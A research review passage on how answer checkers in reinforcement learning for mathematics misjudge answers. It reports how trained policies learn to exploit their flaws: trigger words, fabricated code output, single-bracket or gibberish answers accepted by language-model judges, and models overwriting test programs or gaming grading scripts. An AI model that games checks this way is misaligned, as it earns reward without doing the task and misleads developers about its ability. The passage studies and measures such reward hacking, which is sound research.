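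Even so, the 88 wrong acceptances show that a checker with few false positives on short answers may have more on complicated ones. Undecidability is an unlikely cause, because a checker that rejects whatever it cannot prove equal makes only false negatives when its algebra is too weak. To accept a wrong answer, it must have rounded a value, used an invalid rule or compared the wrong expressions. The last is more likely with long answers, because Math-Verify may parse only part of an answer and compare that part with the reference.

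### Does the order of terms matter?

Aggarwal and colleagues describe three typical failures, all of them wrong rejections. In the first, the reference and the model's answer are

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\cdot\frac{1}{1+v^2}\,\mathrm{e}^{-\frac{u}{2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{2\pi(v^2+1)}\,e^{-u/2}$$

for u > 0 and real v. According to the paper, SymPy misses the equality because the terms appear in a different order and the constant 2π stands separately.

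This explanation doesn't fit, because SymPy automatically sorts the terms of a sum and splits the second fraction into the factors 1/2, 1/π and 1/(v² + 1). If the parser reads both formulas correctly, they are identical before any simplification starts.

Parsing is a more likely cause. The reference has an upright e and the answer has an italic one, and LaTeX writes these with different commands. If the parser reads one as the number 2.718… and the other as a variable, the checker is comparing two different expressions. One answer also puts a comma before the conditions on u and v, while the other uses the word "for". Printing the two parsed expressions would show whether parsing is the cause.

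The second example, −4ni against −4in, also has a different order. SymPy orders factors as well as terms, but the reference has an upright i and the answer an italic one, and the parser may have read only one of them as the square root of −1. *TinyV* gives a similar pair for Prime Verifier, (1 − p²)/3 and (−p² + 1)/3, which also have the same tree once parsed.

In the third example, both answers contain an infinite product, but one uses the variable n and the other m. The reference also includes the words "The generating function is". No program can decide equality for all infinite products, for the same reason as with infinite sums, but this pair is easy because renaming m to n makes the formulas identical. A program could do that without evaluating the product.

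### Identities that need real algebra

None of these examples would tax a good simplifier. Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2025), in *ASyMOB*, made harder ones by inserting complicated expressions that always equal 1 into university-level problems. One of them is

$$\frac{\sinh\!\left(\ln\!\left(Ax + \sqrt{A^2x^2+1}\right)\right)}{Ax}$$

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, sinh t = (eᵗ − e⁻ᵗ)/2. Let u be the expression inside the logarithm. Multiplying u by √(A²x² + 1) − Ax gives 1, so 1/u = √(A²x² + 1) − Ax. Therefore sinh(ln u) = (u − 1/u)/2 = Ax, and the quotient is 1 whenever Ax isn't zero.

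SymPy failed to recognise that two of the five hardest expressions equal 1. These are failures of simplification, since no model's formatting was involved. But the example above is decidable for real A and x, because the exponential cancels the logarithm and leaves only square roots.

When Shalyt and colleagues graded models' answers, SymPy's parser failed on about 9% of the LaTeX answers, so they had a language model translate those into SymPy's notation. They then accepted an answer if it passed either a symbolic or a numerical test.

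The simplifier can also fail on formulas that another program has discovered. SRBench, a benchmark for recovering formulas from data, rounds the constants in a proposed formula to three decimals and then applies a symbolic test. *Vitrify Exact Learning* (2026) reports that this test gave no credit on 20 of 116 physics problems even though the proposed formula matched the test data to within 10⁻⁹. Some of these 20 cases may not be failures of simplification, because rounding a constant can break an exact identity, and close numerical agreement doesn't prove that two formulas are equivalent.

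### Known identities in Maple and Mathematica

*Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions* (Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger test of hard identities, taken from the library, a standard online reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its formulas concern functions such as the gamma function and Bessel functions, which are common in physics but rare in training sets. Experts wrote and proofread the formulas, so nearly all should be correct.

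The researchers translated the formulas into Maple and Mathematica and tried to simplify the difference between the two sides to 0 in each system. If this failed, they evaluated the difference at up to 300 combinations of fixed test values. A formula passed this second test only if every result was below 0.001.

| | Mathematica | Maple |
|---|---|---|
| Translated formulas | 4,713 | 4,114 |
| Confirmed symbolically | 1,235 (26.2%) | 1,084 (26.3%) |
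| Tested numerically | 3,474 | 2,618 |
| Confirmed numerically | 784 (22.6%) | 698 (26.7%) |
| Confirmed by either test, of all translated | 42.8% | 43.3% |

Two of the strongest computer algebra systems therefore proved only about a quarter of these formulas. Weak simplification explains part of the shortfall, but an unknown share comes from the translation. For example, a formula may hold only under a condition stated in the surrounding text, which the translation program could not use. But the systems simplified fewer formulas when the researchers added further assumptions of their own.

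The numerical failures mostly come from missing conditions and branch cuts. Of the 1,784 formulas that failed Mathematica's numerical test, 691 passed at some of the tested values. Maple and Mathematica also follow different conventions. For arccot(−1/2), Maple returns about 2.03 and Mathematica about −1.11. The values differ by π, and each is correct under its system's definition.

As a control, Greiner-Petter and colleagues ran the numerical test on the 1,235 formulas that Mathematica had already proved. The test rejected 94 of them, nearly always because a test value lay outside the range where the formula holds. So a numerical test can reject a true identity even when rounding error is not the cause.

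These formulas come closer to the undecidable cases than any of the answers above. Together, the functions in the library can express everything in Richardson's class, so no program can decide equality for all expressions built from them. But mathematicians have proved the individual formulas, and a program that searched through all possible proofs would eventually find a proof of each. The same applies to any test whose correct verdicts rest on proofs, so a better checker could avoid every error such a test reveals, and none of those errors can be attributed to undecidability alone.

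### Time limits and the other sources of error

Time limits seem to cause few errors on ordinary answers. Xin allowed each comparison five seconds, and none of the SymPy cascade's failures on equivalent pairs was a timeout. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a benchmark of university competition problems, sets the same limit and counts a timeout as "not equivalent". Harder formulas need more time. In the Mathematica tests of the library's formulas, 655 numerical computations exceeded the 30-second limit.

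The table lists what these studies measured for each source of error. The percentages have different denominators, so they don't show which source is the most common overall.

| Source of error | Measured example | Usual result | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Reading boxed answers adds 59.6 points on MATH-500 (*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*) | Right answers rejected | Read every format the model uses |
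| Parsing and text clean-up | Whitespace and punctuation cause 93.0% of default Math-Verify's wrong rejections (Xin) | Right answers rejected | Clean up the text, and record crashes separately |
| Tolerance | All 206 off-by-one answers pass from 10,000 upward (Xin) | Wrong answers accepted | Compare whole numbers exactly |
| Weak simplification | SymPy misses 2 of 5 hard identities (Shalyt and colleagues) | Right answers rejected | Use a complete method where one exists |
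| Timeout | 655 numerical computations on library formulas exceed 30 seconds (Greiner-Petter and colleagues) | Right answers rejected | Allow more time or use a faster method |
| Undecidability | No measured case | At least one wrong verdict somewhere in the class | None for the whole class; restrict the answers |

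## Which errors a trained model can reach

A checker's mistakes affect a policy only when the policy produces answers that the checker misjudges. A right answer gets no reward if the checker misses an identity, but a wrong answer that the checker accepts gets the full reward and becomes more common.

Wrong acceptances have the strongest effect on questions the policy cannot solve. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are wrong and the checker accepts one of them. The group-relative formula gives that answer an advantage of √15, or about 3.87. In the earlier example, where 4 of the 16 answers were right, each right answer got an advantage of only 1.73.

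Whether a model reaches an error also depends on the length of the run. In the 5.3 million outputs of the main *DeepSeek-R1* run, a trigger that appears in one output in 10,000 would have come up about 530 times, while one that appears in one output in a billion would almost certainly not have come up at all.

### Planting errors in a perfect checker

Egashira and colleagues studied this by adding errors to an otherwise perfect checker. The policy had to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can do this exactly, so the researchers could compare the reward the policy received with the correct reward at every step.

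The experiment used two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, each trained for 500 steps with the training algorithm from *DAPO*, a variant of the group-relative method. Each step had 64 questions, with four outputs per question. The difficulty was chosen so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the perfect checker. The table shows how often the trained models answered new questions correctly.

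| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 100% of the right value | 66.9% | 50.8% |
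| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues call the outcomes delay, plateau and collapse. In a delay, the policy learns more slowly but ends up nearly as accurate as it would with a perfect checker. Random errors mostly caused delays. The LaTeX error also caused a delay, because the policies stopped using the marker and then learned normally. In a plateau, accuracy rises but levels off too early. In a collapse, accuracy falls, sometimes to almost zero.

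The plateau with the relative-error rule is the most relevant to symbolic checkers, because many of them accept answers within a tolerance. By about step 50, the policy had learned to get close to the right value, and the checker was accepting nearly every answer, right or wrong. Nearly every output then earned the same reward, so the policy had almost nothing left to learn from and gained nothing by getting the value exactly right.

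Accepting fewer wrong answers did not always help. When the checker accepted only the half of the interval above the right value, or only the half below it, it made fewer errors at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. This was probably because the one-sided rule taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

Tolerances of 10% and 100% are far looser than the Qwen-derived grader's 0.01%. But in a further test with an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, training plateaued even at 0.01% and collapsed at every larger tolerance. One sum in the paper comes to 1043.9201, and a 0.01% tolerance accepts 1044, so the policy can ignore the decimal places.

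### Which triggers spread

Rewarding the words "Certainly" and "python" had very different effects because the policies learned different habits along with them. For "Certainly", they put the word at the start of a mostly correct solution. For "python", they wrote Python code, which they could not run, and made up its output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger. They calculate every output's advantage under a perfect checker, then average over the outputs that contain the trigger. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers in a group are right, and the trigger appears in two right and two wrong answers. Its conditional advantage is then (2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58)/4, or about 0.58. If the trigger appears only in wrong answers, it is −0.58.

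They then trained about 60 more models, each with a different three-word trigger phrase that appeared in 5% to 15% of the outputs before training. The outcome depended on how common the phrase was and on its conditional advantage, as these four examples show.

| Phrase | Outputs containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 | Uses the phrase while solving the problem |
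| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 | Uses the phrase while solving the problem |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Solves the problem without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeats the prompt and gives no answer |

Phrases linked to right answers spread even when they were rare, and led to a plateau. Common phrases linked to wrong answers led to collapse. Rare phrases linked to wrong answers faded because the policy learned to solve the problems before it had received enough rewards for using the phrase.

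A policy that never writes the trigger cannot learn to use it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did not write "python" once during training, so the planted error had no effect on it. A trigger can also be too unreliable for policies to exploit. When the checker accepted outputs containing "python" only half the time, the policies no longer exploited the error.

Using the perfect checker for one step in ten meant that progress was delayed instead of reaching a plateau, but preventing the collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

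These experiments used one simple task and errors the researchers designed. A repeat with a 32-billion-parameter model gave the same pattern, but a real checker has many flaws at once, and some occur only with particular reference answers.

### Missed identities and timeouts

The policy gets no reward when a checker cannot verify an undecidable identity. A sound checker can err only by rejecting a correct answer, even on the self-referential expression built to defeat it. An unsound checker might wrongly accept the expression built to defeat it, but the policy would first have to write out that expression and a number that may have millions of digits.

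Missed identities change how a policy writes its answers. In the experiment with the LaTeX marker, the policies switched to another format. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every right answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Gupta and Joshi cite a milder case with a real checker, in which a policy learned to append a box to its output so that Math-Verify would accept it.

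The policy cannot adapt if the checker rejects every form of the right answer, for instance because it misreads the reference. If this happens for a whole topic, the policy gets no useful signal on it, however long it trains.

Timeouts usually have the same effect as missed identities, because checkers such as the one in *Putnam-AXIOM* treat them as rejections. Training therefore pushes the policy away from expressions that are slow to simplify. Timeouts that depend on how busy the machine is are also unreliable triggers for checker errors, because the same expression may time out on one run and not on another.

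If the developer removes timed-out outputs from the group instead of scoring them 0, a wrong answer that times out doesn't get the negative advantage that other wrong answers get. Wrong answers that are slow to check could then become more common relative to those that are quick to check.

### Near-identities and tolerances

Near-identities, such as the one between e^(π√163) and the nearest whole number, can make a numerical test accept a wrong answer, but they are hard for a policy to exploit. To write a wrong expression that agrees with the reference to 30 digits, a policy would normally need a very precise value for the reference, and in that case it could just give the right answer.

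A tolerance of 0.01% is much easier to exploit, because approximate values are easier to find than exact ones. Any number rounded to five significant digits is within 0.005% of its true value, so the Qwen-derived grader accepts it. If a question asks for the exact value of an integral, a policy can estimate it numerically and submit five digits. This works for any question whose answer is a number, and models often write decimals anyway, so a trained model can clearly reach this error.

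A policy could also turn its estimate into an exact answer that is wrong, such as a nearby fraction. There are about 12,000 fractions between 0 and 1 with denominators up to 200. For a value near 0.5, about one of them falls within the tolerance on average. A checker that requires a fraction but compares decimal values would accept it.

A tighter tolerance helps less if the policy can run code. *Entropy Regularization* sets its tolerance at 10⁻⁶, so a value near 1 must be correct to about seven digits. A numerical integration program can usually produce seven digits as easily as five. To prevent numerical approximation from being used as a shortcut, the checker has to compare exact answers exactly and accept decimals only when the question requires them.

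When the answer is a large whole number, the policy can earn the reward through an ordinary mistake. A set with 20 elements has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 non-empty subsets. A policy that counts the empty set answers 1,048,576, and the grader accepts it. On a set with five elements, the same mistake gives 32 instead of 31 and the grader rejects it, so training rewards the mistake on some questions and penalises it on others.

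### Mistakes that work on many questions

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this kind of conflict in a model small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. The model had about 100,000 parameters and answered 64 multiplication questions, such as 7 × 8. In every version of the experiment, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each question. The researchers varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer.

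Before training, about 12.8% of rewarded answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each accepted wrong answer worked on only one question. When the same wrong answer worked on all 64 questions, the share averaged 16.0% after training, but the ten runs differed widely and half ended below the starting value. At a higher learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points, and it rose in all ten runs.

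The number of questions that share a wrong answer matters because the same parameters produce the answers to every question. If the checker rejects an answer on one question, training makes that answer less likely on the others too. When the researchers gave each question its own copy of the model, the number no longer mattered.

They also compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. One removed the wrong answer that the checker accepted on every question, and the other removed wrong answers that it accepted on only one question each. The first repair led to accuracy 8 points higher than the second at the usual learning rate and 38 points higher at the higher rate.

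In this small model, a shared mistake is always the same two-digit answer, whereas in a language model it would more often be a habit, such as rounding. If the result carries over to language models, developers could use it to decide which parser errors to fix first.

Some parser errors depend on a coincidence. The Qwen-derived grader accepts 11/2 for 1/12 because it deletes the brackets that separate the numerator from the denominator, but no general habit would lead a model to write 11/2 instead of 1/12. A policy would trigger this error only occasionally, and whatever mistake led to it would lose reward on other questions.

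Other grader errors reward habitual mistakes. The grader ignores the outer brackets of intervals, so a policy never has to work out whether the endpoints are included. It also accepts answers that are wrong by a factor of 100, so a policy can confuse percentages with proportions on every question without being penalized. Students often make both mistakes, and a language model is likely to make them too.

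The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which compared several checkers before a training run, found that the Qwen2.5 checker sometimes dropped the exponent when parsing a². This error could be of either kind. If the checker drops the exponent only from the policy's answer, it could accept a² when the reference is a. Whether a policy could use this regularly depends on why the checker drops the exponent.

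*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) shows that a policy can learn to exploit a reward flaw through its final answer. The researchers planted a flaw in a math reward that a negative answer could trigger. In one example, the trained model put a minus sign in front of its answer. In another, it tried several values and settled on −1.

### Answers that restate the question

Suppose a question asks for the value of

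$$\int_0^1 x^2\,dx$$

and the policy copies the integral into its answer box. The reference is 1/3. The integral equals 1/3, so a perfect equality test has to accept it. The same applies to "17 × 23" as an answer to "What is 17 × 23?" and to "the largest root of x³ − x − 1" when the question asks for that root.

These answers are equivalent to the reference, so they are not false positives as defined here. The error is treating equivalence as the whole requirement. A checker with better algebra can make the problem worse. A weak checker may reject the copied integral because it cannot evaluate it, but a stronger one does the calculation the policy was supposed to do and accepts the answer.

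Checking an antiderivative by differentiating it has the same weakness. If the question asks for an antiderivative of f and the policy answers ∫ f(x) dx, differentiating the answer gives f, so the answer passes.

Homework systems deal with this by checking form and value separately. STACK, an open-source system for university mathematics, has one test for algebraic equivalence and others for properties such as being fully factored or in lowest terms. A teacher can combine them, so that a student who leaves x² − 1 unfactored learns that the answer is equivalent but not in the required form. Teachers can also forbid specific words and commands, including the integration command.

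A program can easily perform such checks because they only inspect how an answer is written. A checker used in training could reject any answer containing an integral sign, an infinite sum or a limit, unless the question allows it. For arithmetic questions, it could require a single number.

*Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) includes a grading prompt under which a language model must accept equivalent expressions, including unsimplified ones such as 2/4 for 1/2. This rule is reasonable for measuring whether a model gets the value right, but it doesn't limit how much of the work an answer may leave undone.

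Gupta and Joshi's survey mentions no policy that learned to earn rewards by restating the question. The closest case involves logic puzzles in which the policy was supposed to find a general rule that explained some labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the output gave the right label for each example. Trained models learned to list the labels one by one instead, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Such a list passes the checker without giving a rule, just as a copied integral passes without being evaluated.

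Policies can also learn to copy their prompts. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, the prompt contained the phrase "reason step by", and the policy collapsed into repeating the prompt over and over. The trigger was artificial, but the experiment shows that training can reinforce copying when it earns a reward.

The same may happen with integrals, because copying works on every question of this type and would earn the largest advantage on questions the policy cannot solve. But models rarely give an unevaluated integral as a final answer, and rare triggers linked to wrong answers tended to fade in the decimal experiment. The policy could learn to solve most of the problems in that experiment, though. In a dataset with many integrals that are too hard for the policy, copying would compete with fewer correct answers.

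### Policies trained with symbolic checkers

In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to find counterexamples to altered theorems from undergraduate mathematics. They removed one assumption from each theorem, which usually makes the statement false. They trained the policy with thousands of incomplete symbolic checkers and then had a person review the checkers' verdicts.

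For example, one theorem gives a polynomial of degree 4 as the minimal polynomial of √a + √b, provided that a, b and ab are not squares. The researchers removed the condition on a. The policy gave the counterexample a = 1 and b = 2, for which √a + √b is 1 + √2. This number is a root of x² − 2x − 1, so its minimal polynomial has degree 2.

For each of the 4,707 statements, a language model wrote a separate Python program that checks answers with tools such as SymPy. The programs rely on heuristics and finite simplifications, which the researchers describe as incomplete in theory but correct on the cases that arise. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, trained against these programs for about 1,750 steps.

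One of the researchers then judged 177 of the models' answers without relying on the checkers' verdicts. The checkers had accepted 101 of these answers, of which 99 were valid counterexamples, and rejected 76, of which 74 were invalid. The researchers found no evidence that the policy had learned to exploit the checkers.

This is the most direct evidence that a policy can train against incomplete symbolic checkers without learning to exploit them, but the sample was small. With 2 errors in 101 acceptances, the true error rate could be as high as about 7%. Also, 31 of the 177 answers came from the model before reinforcement learning, and only one person judged the answers.

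The researchers blame none of the four wrong verdicts on a faulty program. That is hard to reconcile with one of the two wrong acceptances. The program was supposed to test whether the answer contradicted the conclusion, and this answer did not, though it met the remaining assumptions.

The design of the reward had a larger effect than these errors. In one version, the policy earned partial credit when its example met the assumptions but did not contradict the conclusion. This taught it to offer counterexamples even when none existed, so it recognised only 33% of true theorems as true, compared with 66% when it earned credit only for contradicting the conclusion.

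Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, gave a model called the setter a stronger incentive to find false positives. The setter invented integration problems and their solutions, and SymPy checked each solution by differentiating it. If the solution passed, the setter earned more reward the more often another model, the solver, failed the problem.

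In this arrangement, a single wrong acceptance could earn the setter the full reward every time. For example, no elementary formula has the derivative e^(x²), so if SymPy wrongly accepted one, the solver could never find a correct formula.

Lai and colleagues describe symbolic checks of this kind as nearly 100% reliable. The solver's results also suggest that false solutions did not become dominant. After training on the invented problems, it solved 67.8% of a separate set of human-written integrals, up from 43.3%.

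In the first 200 steps, the share of the setter's solutions that passed the check rose from 30.6% to 75.5%. Some of this increase probably came from better calculus, and some from learning to write expressions that SymPy can confirm. The researchers don't separate the two.

### What the survey adds

Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies and found that an error's effect on training depends more on whether the policy can exploit it than on how often it occurs. A policy may fail to exploit an error because it never finds an output that triggers it, because the trigger is unreliable, or because honest answers already earn enough reward.

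Several of the studies used programs to test code. In one, incomplete tests accepted wrong programs and inflated the training reward, but the share of wrong acceptances did not grow over 800 steps, and accuracy on new problems was unaffected. In another, the model being trained could overwrite the test program, and two of eight models learned to do this from reinforcement learning alone.

The survey reports that rule-based checkers for mathematics have a precision of at least 0.99, so at most 1 in 100 accepted answers is wrong. Their errors are mostly rejections of correct answers. Language-model checkers are more vulnerable, and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives examples of them accepting gibberish.

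The 0.99 figure comes from fixed sets of answers. People disagreed with 88 of Math-Verify's acceptances on the long answers in Principia VerifyBench, which suggests that precision can be lower on harder material. The survey's evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters.

### Would a stronger policy find more errors?

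The length limit on outputs is one reason to expect that undecidability will not matter, even for much stronger policies. An alphabet of 60 symbols allows about 10¹⁷⁸ possible answers of 100 characters. The theorem does not apply to a finite set like this, because a perfect checker for it exists in principle.

Lai and colleagues limited outputs during training to 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text), far too few for the known expressions that defeat a particular checker. A stronger model also earns more rewards by solving problems correctly, and Gupta and Joshi report that attempts to tamper with the checker succeed most readily when such rewards are scarce.

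The argument from length shows only that no theorem guarantees an error among short answers. Most of the errors that people have measured still occur in short answers, and the existence of a perfect checker for 100-character answers does not help a developer who is using SymPy.

A stronger policy could search for those errors more effectively. If it can run SymPy, it can test how the library treats different expressions before submitting an answer. Math-Verify and SymPy are public, so the policy may have learned their code during earlier training. A policy that tests 1,000 candidates before each submission would test 5.3 billion in a run with 5.3 million outputs.

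The policy still has no access to the reference answer. Its search can find two expressions that SymPy wrongly treats as equal, but this helps only if one of them is the reference. Tools are more useful for finding methods that work without the reference, such as submitting a numerical estimate or copying the integral.

Training can also push a policy towards more complicated expressions if the reward favours them. With a reward that favoured difficulty, the average size of the setter's valid problems grew from about 24 to 44 symbols and operations over three rounds of training. A policy that only answers questions gains nothing from complexity unless the checker wrongly accepts complicated answers more often than simple ones.

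Gupta and Joshi's survey cites an evaluation of 13 leading models on tool-use tasks graded by scripts. The models exploited weaknesses in the grading in 0% to 22.3% of cases, depending on the model. The survey found no studies that trained policies in such settings, so nobody has measured whether training raises these rates.

### Measuring false positives during training

Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured, during reinforcement learning, whether tests on fixed answers underestimate the false positives a model can exploit. They consider it a hypothesis that the error rates of checkers that compare answers with a reference change as the policy learns. The rates of the errors that Egashira and colleagues planted did change this way, but the error rates of an ordinary SymPy-based checker may not.

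A rising reward does not prove that a policy is improving. Suppose a checker accepts 50% of answers at first and 60% later, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows from 5% to 25%. The reward rises by 10 points, but the share of all answers that are right falls from 47.5% to 45%.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a developer cannot detect such a change from the record of a training run alone. They compare a case where every accepted answer is right with one where some are wrong but the checker gives the same verdicts. The policy gets the same rewards in both cases, so it learns in the same way, and the records look alike. Detecting the change requires outside information, such as a person's judgement or a more reliable checker.

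In practice, researchers often collect this information only for rejected answers. Xu and colleagues, for example, rechecked only those. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) accepts every answer that SymPy accepts, so a wrong answer that SymPy accepts is never rechecked. It sends only SymPy's rejections to three language models, and people then inspect 30% of those rejections.

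To estimate how many accepted answers are wrong, a developer must sample those answers. If a person checks 300 of them and finds no errors, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. That estimate applies only to the policy at that point in training. In the decimal experiment, the checker went from rejecting most wrong answers to accepting nearly all of them within about 50 steps, so a single sample at the start would have missed the change.

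## Checkers that use language models or formal proofs

Suppose a question asks for an angle, the reference answer is π/4 and the policy outputs 45°. A checker that drops the degree sign compares π/4 with 45 and rejects a correct answer. A language model given the question can identify the two as the same angle, so some developers use one as the checker, either for every answer or only for those that a symbolic checker has rejected. Other developers translate the two answers into a formal language and look for a proof that they are equal. Both methods recover correct answers that symbolic checkers miss, but a language model may also accept nonsense, and a proof doesn't show that the original answers are equal if the translation is wrong.

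### How many right answers there are to recover

Huang, Zeng and colleagues collected 8,000 model answers to questions from four training sets (*Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, 2025). They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label each answer right or wrong, and its labels closely matched those of two people on a sample of 200. The researchers then tested three rule-based checkers on the answers from the strongest model. For each checker, at least 99% of the answers it accepted were right. The table shows recall, the share of right answers that a checker accepts.

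| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl (a training library) | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

The verl checker rejects 14% of correct answers, and the other two rule-based checkers reject 7% to 8%. The paper's summary gives the 14% figure for rule-based checkers in general. The checkers also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, because only those models solve the questions with complicated answers.

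One of the rejected answers is n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, the number of ways to choose 4 things from n. The reference answer was written as C with a lower index n and an upper index 4, which a language model can interpret correctly but a parser can easily read as the fourth power of a variable.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, trained 14 models for this task, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each reads the question, the whole output and the reference, and returns a verdict without writing out reasoning. On mathematics answers from datasets kept out of training, Math-Verify was right 87.7% of the time, the smallest xVerify model 91.9% and the best one 95.7%.

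### Asking a language model only after a rejection

A hybrid checker runs the symbolic test first and uses the language model only if that test rejects the answer. This saves computation, and the hybrid accepts every answer the symbolic test accepts, including wrong ones.

The fallback's task is hard because most of the answers it receives are wrong. Huang and colleagues found that random guessing had a precision of 0.17 on answers that Math-Verify had rejected, so only about one in six of these answers was right. On the same answers, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.49. General-Verifier, a model of the same size that other researchers had trained to check answers, had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.86.

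Huang and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge answers, using about 20,000 examples. They then trained policies from Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, using Math-Verify alone and with each of three fallbacks. The first two columns below, calculated from the paper's precision and recall, show how many answers each checker accepts for every 1,000 right answers in a fixed sample from DeepScaleR. The last column shows each policy's average score on six benchmarks at its best point in training.

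| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Policy's best average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 935 | 5 | 55.1% |
| With the reasoning model | 968 | 14 | 58.3% |
| With the same model, trained to judge | 973 | 17 | 58.1% |
| With General-Verifier | 987 | 6 | 57.8% |

All three fallbacks raised the score by about 3 points when a rule-based checker graded the benchmarks, and by 1.5 to 2 points when GPT-4o did. These gains also depend on few problems. With the untrained reasoning model, three more correct answers on AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems, account for more than a third of the 3.2-point gain.

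The trade-off between recovering right answers and accepting wrong ones is worse on harder questions. On Skywork-OR1, adding the untrained reasoning model recovered about 26 right answers per 1,000 but accepted about 33 wrong ones. The paper reports that hybrids keep precision above 98%, but its figures give 95.4% for this hybrid. On the same questions, General-Verifier recovered 99 right answers and accepted about 9 wrong ones.

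### TinyV as a fallback in training

Xu and colleagues, who had counted the correct answers that Prime Verifier rejects, built TinyV to recover such answers during training. This 1.5-billion-parameter model takes the question, the reference answer and the rejected answer, and returns only "True" or "False". Larger language models labeled its 159,000 training examples, half of which were correct answers and half incorrect. Using TinyV increased the computing resources needed for training by only 6%. A version that reasoned before answering was too slow.

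When the researchers trained policies with Prime Verifier alone, it wrongly rejected about 20% of outputs on average. Early in training, it marked every answer in the group wrong for 50% of questions, whereas the language models did so for 35%. For the 15% of questions that make up the difference, the policy had solved the problem at least once but learned nothing from it.

The table compares policies trained with and without TinyV. HardVerify-Math is a set of 250 questions chosen because their answers are hard to check.

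| Policy and checker | HardVerify-Math | MATH-500 | AMC | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% |

The large gains are on HardVerify-Math, which language models graded. TinyV had learned from language models' verdicts, so a style of answer that misleads both TinyV and the graders would also raise the score. On the other benchmarks, which Prime Verifier graded, the changes are small except for a gain of nearly 5 points on AMC, and two of the six are negative. The training questions also favoured TinyV, because Xu and colleagues had selected questions on which Prime Verifier had made mistakes.

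### A checker that accepted a single bracket

When Huang and colleagues used the reasoning model they had trained as a judge, the reward suddenly rose after about 450 training steps. At each saved checkpoint, they had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 sampled questions, and those grades showed no improvement. The policy's benchmark scores then fell and training collapsed. The 58.1% in the table comes from before the collapse.

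The policy had learned to submit either a single character, such as an opening curly bracket, or a long string of random symbols. In one case the reference was 0.3 and the answer was just the bracket. The checker filled in the missing number from the reference, read the answer as the set {0.3}, treated a set containing one number as equivalent to that number, and judged the answer correct.

Gupta and Joshi describe a similar failure with a different language-model checker, in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit nothing. Larger models are not reliably safer as checkers. Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases as right answers 80.6% of the time, compared with 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

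Results on Huang and colleagues' fixed sample did little to predict the checker's failure. On this sample, the checker that failed accepted 17 wrong answers for every 973 right ones, while the untrained version, which completed a full run without failing, accepted 14 for every 968. The sample came from a model that was trying to solve the problems, so it contained no answers that were just a bracket.

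### Testing with prepared nonsense

The researchers then wrote such answers themselves, preparing 13 kinds of worthless answer for each of about 471 questions. The table shows how often some of the checkers accepted four of these kinds. A false assurance is an opening such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct", and a false explanation adds that the writer has checked each step.

| Checker | False assurance | False explanation | Empty symbols | Gibberish |
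|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, 1.5B | 21.7% | 25.5% | 23.6% | 20.8% |
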